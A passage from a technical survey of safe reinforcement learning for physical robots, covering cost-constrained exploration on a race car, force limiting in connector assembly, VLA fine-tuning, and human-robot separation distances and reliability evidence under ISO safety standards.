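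The theorem's value for λ is also far too large to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven state variables, costs of at most 1, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and error bars two deviations wide, λ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add about 720 to the predicted cost of an episode, even though the true discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the prior policy would almost always be in control.

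In the pole task, the researchers instead tried several values of λ. Larger values kept the cost within its limit more reliably, while smaller ones earned more reward. Tuning λ this way is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover a smaller λ.

### Five training runs on a real car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then improved that policy with data from the real car. In five training runs, the reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and the reported cost stayed within the constraint throughout.

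In a second experiment, the researchers trained the prior policy without a simulator, using 25,000 recorded steps (roughly ten minutes of driving) and penalising the policy for going where the model was uncertain. SOOPER again improved the policy and met the cost constraint. This is useful for robots that are hard to simulate well, although here a simulator-trained policy drove the car to collect the recordings.

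On the real car, the researchers compared SOOPER only with its own prior policy, so these tests don't show how much the switching rule contributed. They compared it with other methods in simulation. On five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so.

### What the cost limit allows

The constraint on the car limits expected cumulative cost, so an individual episode can exceed the budget. The simulated results average the cost over 128 episodes at a time, which gives little information about the worst episode.

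An episode within the budget can also include a collision. At each step, the cost is the car's kinetic energy if the car is within the radius of a tyre, plus 1 if it has left the arena. Unlike the costs in Safety Gym, this one depends on how hard the car hits. If the car weighs 2 kg and the cost is in joules, a budget of 15 allows a quarter of a second of contact at 1 m/s, or a single step of contact at almost 3.9 m/s. Neither would destroy foam or rubber, but either might injure a person's ankle.

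Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on individual states to future work. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) constrain every state the robot visits. Their method predicts how dangerous each state is from nearby measurements, with error bars from a Gaussian process. A state counts as safe only if its danger is below the threshold and the robot can reach it safely and return to the starting region without passing through an unsafe state.

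This suits a rover that skids on sand and must avoid getting stuck in a crater. But Shinde and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the probability of each outcome of an action, such as how likely it is to skid, even though it doesn't know which places are dangerous. For the race car, the unknown is how it will move.

### Checking a policy against several possible cars

In Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), Vignola and colleagues also use neural networks to model the car. They require a policy to satisfy the constraints under several possible models. Suppose a constraint has a limit of 15, and five models predict values of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 16 for a policy. The average, 11.2, is within the limit, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one model predicts 16.

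Vignola and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty requires careful tuning, because the program can explore too long or stop too early. SBSRL instead requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. Once no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, and the program stops exploring.

Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can only find policies it can reach through a series of safe ones. A car that passes a tyre on the left may not discover a faster route on the right, because the routes in between run into the tyre.

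| | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| When the program checks safety | Before every action | When it chooses a policy for the next episode |
| If the check fails | The prior policy takes over | The program looks for another policy |
| Starting knowledge for the car | A simulator or 25,000 recorded steps | 25,000 recorded steps |
| Training runs on the car | 5 for each kind of prior policy | 3, with 75 episodes each |
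| Comparison on the car | The prior policy | The prior policy, and a version that uses only the average prediction |

SBSRL earned more reward than its prior policy on the real car and met the cost constraint in all reported episodes. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. This comparison is especially useful because both versions started from the same data and models, but three runs are weak evidence of how large the difference is.

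Vignola and colleagues set the budget at 15 to allow minor contact with the tyres. Their program meets the constraint for each model only approximately, because it searches for the policy with a Lagrangian-type method. SBSRL does its check before the episode, so it has no backup if the car starts to slide unexpectedly during the episode.

The theorem for SBSRL shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode if the program draws its models from a Gaussian process and draws enough that at least one is close to the real car everywhere. The number required can be enormous. Suppose the state has seven variables, the bound on the complexity of the dynamics is 1, and a randomly drawn function has a 37% chance of meeting the accuracy requirement when the true function is zero. The formula Vignola and colleagues use then gives about 167,000 models for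 99% confidence, or about 6 billion if the complexity bound is 2.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian process experiments, where SBSRL kept two simulated tasks within their limits and the average-only version did not. On the real car they used five neural networks, because a Gaussian process would have been too slow. It takes about a thousand times as long to process ten times as much data. The program also had to combine the last five measurements to account for delays, so each prediction depended on 45 numbers. They call the neural version an "empirical heuristic" that the theorems don't cover.

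### When the networks agree and are wrong

Both methods rely on the networks in the ensemble disagreeing wherever their predictions are unreliable. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first, such as the variation in the car's path caused by dust on the floor, remains however much data the program has. The second comes from missing data and shrinks as the car drives more. Disagreement between the networks should reveal this second kind.

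But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose the car has never cornered faster than 2 m/s. At that speed, a corner with a radius of 1 metre needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 4 m/s², which the tyres can easily provide. At 4 m/s the same corner needs 16 m/s², but tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 provide at most 9.8 m/s². The tightest turn the car can make at that speed has a radius of about 1.6 metres, so it runs wide.

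None of the data show a car losing its grip, so all five networks might predict that the car will follow the corner as before and pass the tyre with 0.28 to 0.32 metres to spare. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.014 metres, so the action easily passes the two-deviation test. The exploration bonus wouldn't reveal the danger either, because the networks' close agreement makes this region look well understood.

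Part of the problem, according to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), is that the networks in a standard ensemble differ only because of randomness in training, such as their starting weights and the order of the data. Their disagreement doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from having collected one set of data rather than another. In the paper's experiments, randomness in training appeared to account for most of the uncertainty from these two sources, which helps explain why ensembles often work well.

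Adding more networks to the ensemble may not help much. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no appreciable improvement with more than ten, and notes that the error bars of ensembles rarely match those of Gaussian processes away from the data. But the error bars of Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that someone has to choose, as with the drone.

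Training a policy in a model makes any error in the model more dangerous, because the policy is optimised for high predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy can find and exploit the places where the model is wrong. If all the networks wrongly predict that the car can corner at 4 m/s, the policy will tend to choose that speed because it reaches the goal sooner. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits imagined episodes to regions where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. This prevents the policy from exploiting errors where the networks disagree, but not errors that all the networks share.

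An ensemble can also rank situations correctly by uncertainty but misjudge how large the uncertainty is. In the earlier example, a standard deviation of 0.16 metres triggered the switch to the prior policy. If the ensemble had estimated 0.08 metres instead, the lower bound would have been 0.14 metres and the car would have continued. The estimated chance of hitting the tyre would have been 1 in 11,000, when the true chance was about 1 in 33.

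Engineers can correct the scale by comparing predictions with data that the networks didn't train on and widening the error bars until they cover enough of the errors. Wendl and colleagues mention such recalibration as an option, and Kushwaha and Biron calculated the margin for their filter in a similar way. But the test data also come from conditions the robot has already experienced. If the car has never gone faster than 2 m/s, engineers can't use this test to check whether the error bars are wide enough at 4 m/s.

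Wendl and colleagues report that their ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates. They base this on the rewards and costs in their experiments rather than on a count of how often the car's next state fell within the error bars. The experiments suggest that disagreement among an ensemble's models is informative, since ignoring it led to higher costs on Vignola and colleagues' car. They are less informative about states without data, because the car started from a cautious policy or 25,000 recorded steps and moved outward gradually.

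Gradual expansion is probably the best protection against this problem. If the car first tries the corner at 2.2 m/s and slides slightly, the networks can learn from that before the car reaches 4 m/s. However, both methods limit how much the car's speed may increase between episodes only through the estimated uncertainty. If the ensemble is overconfident, the prior policy may not take over until the car is already sliding, a situation it was never trained on. At 4 m/s and 60 decisions a second, the car travels almost 7 cm between decisions, more than the 5 cm margin in the example.

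## Connector assembly: limiting force where contact is part of the task

The race car's cost budget allowed some contact with the tyres. Plugging in a connector requires contact, so the constraint has to limit force. A minimum distance between the arm and its surroundings, like the geometric limits in air hockey, would make the task impossible.

Contact force can rise faster than a policy can react. Suppose the plug, socket and gripper together have a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre. If the arm holds its commanded position rigidly, an error of 1 mm in the socket's location produces a force of 50 newtons. At 0.1 m/s, the arm covers that millimetre in 10 milliseconds, but a policy that makes 10 decisions a second may not react for another 90 milliseconds. A force sensor gives no advance warning, because it reads zero until the parts touch.

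Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, point out that a policy that commands positions can cause unbounded forces if its target lies inside an obstacle. The robot therefore needs a faster controller between the policy and the motors.

### Compliant control

The usual choice is an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

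F = k_p · e + k_d · ė.

Here e is the distance to the target, ė is its rate of change, and k_p and k_d are the stiffness and damping, as in the H1's joint controller. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 cm inside a solid surface makes the arm push with 100 newtons.

A softer spring would reduce the force but make the arm less accurate. At 200 newtons per metre, the arm would push with only 10 newtons, but 4 newtons of friction could hold the plug 2 cm from its target. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off for circuit boards in *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots. An overly stiff controller might bend the pins, while an overly soft one might make it hard to move the board into position quickly.

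A successor system, HIL-SERL, keeps the spring stiff and instead limits e, the distance between the arm and its target. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) cap this distance at Δ, even if the policy requests a target farther away. With Δ = 5 mm and the stiffer spring, the spring force is at most 10 newtons.

The paper's bound on the total force is k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f, where f is the control frequency, 1,000 cycles a second. The second term covers the error flipping from −Δ to Δ within one cycle. With a damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre, this term alone is 800 newtons, so the bound is much too loose to protect a connector. In ordinary motion at 0.1 m/s, damping contributes only about 8 newtons.

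Neither term includes the arm's momentum. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits the connector at 0.1 m/s, the force peaks at v · √(m · k) = 0.1 × √(3 × 50,000), or about 39 newtons, about 12 milliseconds later, even if the motors stop pushing at contact. To keep the peak below 5 newtons, the arm would have to approach at no more than 1.3 cm/s.

### Small workspaces, demonstrations and a person at the controls

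HIL-SERL combines this controller with several precautions. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times using a SpaceMouse, a handheld device for steering the arm. The robot starts every attempt close to the goal. When it learned to insert a memory card, for example, its starting position varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction. The person watches the training and takes over when the robot gets stuck or seems about to get into trouble.

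Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn, and the longest, fitting a timing belt, took 6 hours. After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each individual task. Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted a car dashboard panel.

Luo and colleagues state that the robot learned to assemble a computer motherboard without damaging its delicate components, and the computer started afterwards. That rules out serious damage to the parts the computer needs to start, but a slightly bent pin could still work. They mainly measured success, speed and human intervention, so the results don't show how close the forces came to causing damage.

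### A force limit that shrinks on contact

A fixed force limit low enough for delicate contact also slows the arm when nothing is in the way. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) use a limit that is high in free space and falls once the arm detects contact. They trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm, to insert Harting industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm.

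The policy makes 10 decisions a second, and an impedance controller converts them into forces 500 times a second. The program limits the force along each axis separately before the commands reach the robot. The limit is 30 newtons in free space and settles at 5 newtons in contact.

A simpler rule shows how this works. Suppose the allowed force is 50/(1 + F/50) newtons, where F is the force the sensor has just measured. The policy keeps pushing as hard as it can, and each measurement equals the previous command. Before contact, F is 0 and the limit is 50. The next limits are 25, 33.3, 30, 31.3 and 30.8 newtons. They settle where the measured force equals the allowed force:

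F = 50/(1 + F/50), or F² + 50F − 2,500 = 0,

which gives F ≈ 31 newtons. Near this point, an extra newton of measured force lowers the next limit by about 0.38 newtons, so any deviation shrinks at each step. If it lowered the limit by more than 1 newton, deviations would grow.

Stranghöner and colleagues use an exponential rule:

F_lim = F_max · (α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ)).

F_max is the force limit in free space, α_min is the fraction of it that the arm may always use, and θ sets how quickly the limit falls as contact force rises. With F_max = 30 newtons and α_min = 0, a balance point of 5 newtons requires θ ≈ 2.8. Near that point, each extra newton of contact force lowers the next limit by 1.8 newtons, so the limit alternates between 30 newtons and almost zero instead of settling, and the arm would hammer on the connector. With α_min = 0.12 and θ ≈ 1.7, the force settles at 5 newtons.

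### Where the rigid-contact assumption fails

The calculation assumes rigid contact, in which the force measured at one step equals the force commanded at the step before. This is reasonable for a plug pressing steadily against a hard stop. It fails on impact, because the arm's momentum adds to the commanded force. It also fails if the plug meets something soft, such as a rubber seal, because the measured force then builds up gradually and the limit stays high while the arm keeps moving in.

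To test the limit on the real arm, the researchers commanded a 20-newton push against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the force took an average of 0.3 seconds to settle within 1 newton of the 5-newton target. With the settings in the example above, the ideal rule would take about 8 milliseconds, but it leaves out measurement noise and signal smoothing in the controller, both of which Stranghöner and colleagues mention. Once settled, the force stayed close to 5 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The limit therefore controls sustained pushing well, but a fragile pin could break during the first 0.3 seconds.

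A wrist sensor can also miss forces between the parts being joined. If a plug wedges between two walls that each slope 5° from vertical, a downward push of 5 newtons presses on each wall with about 29 newtons, ignoring friction. The sideways forces cancel, so the sensor registers only the 5-newton push.

### Results after three hours

Fixed routines handled the approach, the rough alignment and the steps after insertion. During insertion, the policy controlled only two directions of movement and one rotation, which left much less room for harmful exploration. The table shows the results after three hours of training. All the learning methods started with 20 demonstrations, except the one marked "without demonstrations or corrections".

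| Method | Success | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100% | 3.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without corrections | 45% | 7.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without demonstrations or corrections | 35% | 7.9 s |
| Imitation of the person, with the same fixed routines | 80% | 7.4 s |
| HIL-SERL, without fixed routines | 65% | 7.4 s |
| Human expert steering the arm | 100% | 4.5 s |

The researchers tested each learned policy in 20 attempts, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. They trained each method only twice.

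Stranghöner and colleagues also compared the shrinking limit with a fixed limit like HIL-SERL's while a person demonstrated the task. The person always succeeded with the shrinking limit, taking 4.5 seconds on average, and succeeded 90% of the time with the fixed one, taking 5.2 seconds. This shows that the shrinking limit makes the task easier, but it doesn't compare the risk of damage. They don't report how often the force exceeded 5 newtons during the three hours of learning.

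### What the person contributes to safety

A person can see problems that a force limit can't detect, such as a plug slipping in the gripper or a cable about to catch. A person who takes over prevents the immediate problem and shows the program how to recover. In SHaRe-RL, the person's commands pass through the same force limits as the policy's, so a clumsy correction can't push much harder than the policy could.

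But people are too slow to stop an impact. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels another 2.5 cm in that time, and the impact force in the earlier example peaks in a twentieth of that time. The controller therefore has to handle fast events, leaving the person to handle problems that develop over seconds.

Human supervision also provides no formal guarantee, because nobody can prove that an operator will notice and correct every problem. If a training session needs 100 corrections and the operator has an independent 95% chance of making each one, the chance of making all of them is about 0.6%. Operators intervene less as the policy improves, and may be less alert when a rare failure occurs.

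Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long interventions to complete the task, because the learning program then overestimates how much reward will follow from the states in those interventions. Stranghöner and colleagues let operators add risk by deliberately causing rare failures so that the policy could learn to recover.

### Fine-tuning large models on real robots

Researchers have since applied this practice to *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A VLA model already performs many tasks reasonably well, so exploration can start from sensible movements instead of random ones.

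Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, keep the VLA model fixed and train a small network to adjust its proposals. They tested this on four tasks, including plugging in an Ethernet cable and driving a small screw. The small network learns to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²,

where Q is the predicted reward, x describes the current situation, a is the chosen sequence of movements, ã is the VLA model's proposal, and β sets how strongly the network has to stay close to that proposal. This is a penalty, so it doesn't set a maximum deviation. If the predicted reward rises steadily by g for each unit of change, the best deviation is g/(2β), and doubling the expected gain doubles the deviation. The penalty also measures differences in movement, and near a stiff socket a small difference in movement can mean a large difference in force.

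With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, the robot became up to three times faster at the hardest part of the tasks. On the screw task, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%. When an Ethernet plug didn't go in at the first attempt, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated. This worked well, but the reward didn't penalize force, so it would equally have encouraged a rougher technique that worked faster.

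The main safety measures during learning were the penalty for deviating and a person who could override the robot. Xu and colleagues say that their setup, unlike the original HIL-SERL, had no box limiting where the arm could explore. The small network chose movements for 0.2 seconds at a time and received no force measurements, so any protection from sudden forces had to come from the robot's lower-level controller. The researchers report success and speed, but not the number of excessive forces or damaged parts.

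Other teams rely on people too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, combine physical takeovers with corrections in language, and report 100% success on three tasks after 101 minutes. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and that human guidance made learning more efficient.

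*BEE* (2026) uses human corrections to constrain what the robot learns. A model predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections are in each direction. The policy has more freedom in directions where people's corrections vary. Its average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for the method from *RL Token*, and it needed the fewest interventions on the real-robot tasks. But the constraint comes from human behaviour, so it limits force only as much as people's corrections do.

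Intervention rates are a common measure in this work. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a UR5e arm with demonstrations and corrections, evaluates learning by success, intervention and efficiency. A falling intervention rate shows that the robot needs less help, but it is a poor measure of safety because a person may step in when the robot is slow, or fail to step in when a connector is under too much force.

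*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids dangerous exploration on hardware by training the VLA model inside a learned simulator that predicts future camera images. The simulator learns about danger from unsafe attempts in conventional simulation, and the real robot contributes only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Because the training data include no real accidents, the simulator's predictions of danger depend on how well simulated accidents match real ones. Each method was tested only 10 times per task on a real arm, so even a result with no collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

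A VLA model needs a force limit even when it is told to be gentle. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) reports that no published study has shown that an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N" by itself reduces measured forces on real hardware. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) uses a language model to choose the arm's stiffness for a task, but a controller that runs 1,000 times a second handles abnormal contact, so a slow language model does not delay the response to a collision.

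The survey also finds no standard procedure for evaluating the safety of contact forces, which makes results hard to compare. Some researchers measure harm directly. Padalkar's dissertation (2026), which has the same title as Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, evaluates learning methods partly by spilled liquid, collisions and contact forces.

Brown and colleagues trained a policy to insert pegs in a simulator where a peg breaks if the force on it exceeds a threshold. The policy can command either a position or a force along each axis, so it can press down gently while searching sideways for the hole. It broke up to five times fewer pegs than policies that command only positions. In more than 1,600 insertions on a real arm, it also used about 30% less force than policies that adjust the arm's stiffness. These policies had learned in simulation, so the results describe trained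 policies rather than exploration on hardware.

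## Robots near people: separation distance, contact limits and the evidence a safety standard asks for

In assembly, the force that matters usually acts at the gripper, where a sensor can measure most of it. But any part of a robot can hit a person nearby, even when the robot isn't doing its task.

Futurism, a technology news site, describes a video of a Unitree G1 humanoid that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it. As it hit the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and struck him on the nose, making it bleed.

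The video doesn't show why the robot thrashed. Eren Chen, who shared the footage, says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company. He claims that reinforcement learning had trained the G1 to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall, and that it kicked the man while trying. Futurism reports that G1s often thrash after falls in other videos, though not always. This fits Chen's claim, but a faulty sensor or a walking controller that stayed active after the fall could cause the same thrashing. Chen blames "existing" policies, so even by his account the robot was running a finished policy and was not learning at the time.

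If he is right, the robot may not have broken any limit it was trained to respect. A policy that learns to stand up in an empty simulator loses no reward by kicking the air. It can keep every joint within its position, speed and torque limits, avoid hitting itself, and still kick a bystander, because none of those constraints account for people nearby.

### Keeping a distance or limiting the contact

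ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the international safety standard for industrial robots. A separate document, ISO/TS 15066, set out detailed rules for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a web page without a named author, the 2025 revision absorbed those rules and replaced "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term makes sense because an arm's safety depends on how it is used, including whether it carries a foam gripper or a knife.

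The rules allow two main ways to protect people. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot keeps far enough away to stop before anyone can reach it. With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but only if the force and pressure stay below set limits.

The required separation is

S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time t_r to react and the robot takes t_s to stop, travelling a distance b as it brakes. The margin z covers sensing errors.

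Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With a sensing margin of 0.2 metres, the separation has to be

1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

The person's own movement accounts for 0.64 metres of this distance, so stopping the robot sooner helps more than its short braking distance suggests. The table shows the result for other speeds, assuming the robot always brakes equally hard.

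| Robot's speed | Stopping time | Required separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.12 m |

A robot can therefore work closer to people if it slows down as they approach. But the calculated distance is too short if a person moves faster than assumed. Someone running at 4 m/s would need to be 2.05 metres from the robot in the example, so a system set for walking pace doesn't protect them.

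For power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 gives a force limit for each region of the body. In a steady squeeze, the limit is 140 newtons for the chest or the hand and 65 newtons for the face. Most limits double for a brief impact in which the body part can move away, but those for the head and face do not.

The specification estimates the force of an impact with the same formula as for the connector, but combines the masses of the body part and the robot:

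F = v · √(μ · k), with μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r).

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_h and m_r are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The chest counts as 40 kg with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg, and the impact force stays below the 280-newton limit at speeds up to about 0.63 m/s.

The force limit for the face is much lower, at 65 newtons. The head counts as 4.4 kg and the face has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so a robot's foot with an effective mass of 1 kg, kicking at 3 m/s, would hit it with about 740 newtons. To stay below the limit, the foot would have to move at no more than 0.26 m/s, which is too slow for a robot to recover its balance.

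The pressure limits cover sharp or narrow parts. A push of 50 newtons produces 1 newton per cm² through a 50 cm² pad, but 250 newtons per cm² through a 0.2 cm² screwdriver tip, which is more than twice the limit of 110 for the face.

### A shield for an arm that learns beside a person

A speed limit for contact is easy to enforce on any policy, including a random one, but it slows the robot even when nobody is near. Separation monitoring allows higher speeds, but the program has to check at every moment whether the arm could still stop before reaching a person.

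Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safety filter, which they call a shield, that makes this check during learning. Five times a second, the policy picks a target position for each joint. The shield checks the resulting motion 250 times a second:

1. Measure the positions of the person's joints and enclose each body part in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) large enough to cover the measurement error.
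2. Enlarge the capsules to include everywhere the person could be before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. Enclose everything the arm would sweep through during the next step and a full stop afterwards.
4. If the two sets of capsules don't overlap, carry out the step. Otherwise, run the stopping motion verified earlier.

As with the verified braking motions for industrial arms, the robot always has a safe stop available. Here, though, the person moves after the check. The stored stop remains valid because the enlarged capsules already contain every position the person could reach before the arm stops.

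The shield brakes much harder than the arm does in normal motion. A joint moving at 2 rad/s stops in 0.225 seconds with a deceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and a jerk limit of 400 rad/s³. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 metres in that time. The joint would need 1.13 seconds to stop with the limits for normal motion, 2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³. The shield would then have to allow for 2.3 metres of hand movement, which would leave the arm almost unable to work at the same table as a person.

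Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated six-joint arm on a table where a person, animated from a motion-capture recording, walked up and used a wrench. The arm had to reach random positions in one task, and in the other the person stood in the way of the shortest path. A collision counted as dangerous if the arm was still moving.

| Task | Shield | Episodes with a dangerous collision | Task success |
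|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | No | about 20% | about 65% |
| Random positions | Yes | 0% | about 65% |
| Person in the way | No | nearly all at first, about 25% later | did not learn to reach the goal |
| Person in the way | Yes | 0% | learned to go around the person |

With random positions, the shield did not reduce the final success rate, although the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

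In the second task, the shield probably helped because a collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to discover a way around. The reward may have contributed too, because the arm lost 1 point for each step before the goal. It lost 10 points if it crashed after 10 steps, but 100 if it searched for all 100 steps. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, without success, so the reward alone doesn't explain the result.

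All of this took place in simulation with a single recording, shifted by up to 20 cm and started at different times. The guarantee doesn't depend on the recording, but it depends on the 2 m/s limit on human speed, a known bound for the measurement error, and the robot arm following its planned motion exactly. Someone who stumbles and flings out an arm can move a hand faster than 2 m/s, and the proof then no longer applies. Thumm and Althoff point to a way to include the robot arm's tracking errors, which would make the capsules larger.

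The shield also stops the arm even when a light touch would be harmless. A less cautious version could slow the arm to a permitted contact speed before the person can reach it, combining the two routes in the standard. That version would have to determine which body part the arm might touch and whether the arm could trap the person against the table.

### Learned distances to the human body

Capsules are quick to check, but they include a lot of empty space around a person. A neural network can represent the body's surface more closely. Liu and colleagues used one in their 2022 experiments with TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. The network takes a point and the person's pose, and returns the distance from the point to the nearest part of the body.

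The robot evaluates this function at several points along its arm. At each point, the distance d has to stay above a threshold δ, which gives the constraint

δ − d ≤ 0.

The function is smooth, so the program can also calculate which joint movements would increase the distance. ATACOM, the method from the air hockey experiments, uses this calculation to move the arm in directions that satisfy the constraint.

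The threshold has to exceed the distance from any part of the arm's surface to the nearest point. Suppose the arm is 5 cm in radius and the points lie 20 cm apart along its centre. The surface midway between two points is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 cm, from each of them, so a threshold of 10 cm would allow the arm to touch someone there. If the network can also overestimate distances by up to 3 cm, the threshold has to be more than 14.2 cm.

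That correction requires a bound on the network's largest error, which an average error measured on test poses doesn't provide. A network with an average error of 1 cm could still be wrong by 10 cm when someone crouches in a way the training data didn't include. The network also describes only the body, so it can leave out a ladder the person is carrying. A capsule method can leave out the ladder too, but its errors for the body are easier to bound.

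Liu and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to deliver a cup while a person moved around the same table. The robot had about 9 collisions on average over 2 million training steps, with a standard deviation of about 8. If it made 30 decisions a second, the rate they used for other arm tasks, it would collide about once every two hours. That rate is low for a robot that is still learning, but far too high for one working beside a real person.

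They then ran the finished policy on the real robot, which delivered a cup filled with sugar instead of water while a person looked at a phone and reached for an object. In 25 trials the robot never hit the person, and it succeeded in 96% of them. Its closest distance to the person averaged 18.5 cm. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers that distance in 0.09 seconds, less than half the time the arm in Thumm and Althoff's simulation needs to stop from full speed. The trials therefore show that the robot could keep clear of ordinary movements, but not that it would always have stopped before someone could reach it.

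The robot also needed a motion-capture system to locate the person, and few workplaces have cameras on all sides and markers on every worker. Liu and colleagues say safety requires accurate perception and a controller that follows commands closely.

### How many hours without a failure

Twenty-five trials without a collision sound reassuring, but a robot that hits someone in 11% of trials would get through 25 of them unscathed about 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for operating hours. If a robot has a probability p of a dangerous failure in any hour, the chance of N hours without one is

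(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N hours without a failure is therefore about 3/N. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has at most one dangerous failure per million hours, it has to run for about 3 million hours without one. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

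The largest figures from real humanoids are well short of 3 million hours. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids have logged more than 65,000 hours, about 2% of that total. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would support a claimed rate of only about one dangerous failure in 22,000 hours. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so their hours provide little evidence about safety when people walk past.

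A large fleet could collect the hours faster. For example, 150 robots each running 20 hours a day would reach 3 million hours in 1,000 days. But if the company updated the policy every 30 days, each version would run for only 90,000 hours, enough to support a rate of about one in 30,000 hours.

Engineers can't simply add up the hours of successive versions, because a small change to a network's weights can change its behaviour in a rare situation that nobody tested. The problem is much worse for a robot that is still learning. Thumm and Althoff's program updated its networks about every 200 decisions, or about 40 seconds of motion, so no version of the policy existed long enough to produce useful evidence about rare failures.

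### A separate safety function

Machinery standards avoid this problem by basing the safety claim on a separate, simpler system, such as one that stops the robot when a person comes within 1.09 metres. If that system works regardless of what the policy does, the policy can change without invalidating the evidence.

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. *Performance level d* means an average of one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made this level, with a redundant design, the default for industrial robots. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller on an earlier version of Digit meets performance level d.

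Engineers don't need 3 million hours of testing to establish such a rate, because they can calculate it from the parts. Suppose two independent channels can each stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If a test every 24 hours finds any failed channel, the rate at which both fail between tests is about

(0.00001)² × 24 = 0.0000000024 per hour,

or one failure in about 400 million hours. Some failures disable both channels at once, such as a power surge or a mistake in shared software. If 2% of each channel's failures are of this kind, they add one dangerous failure in 5 million hours. The shared failures then determine the result almost entirely, and the system still reaches level d.

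The calculation works for relays and processors, whose failure rates manufacturers know from large numbers of units. It works less well for a neural network that detects people. The network can miss someone in an unusual pose even when all its hardware works, and two networks trained on the same data may miss the same person.

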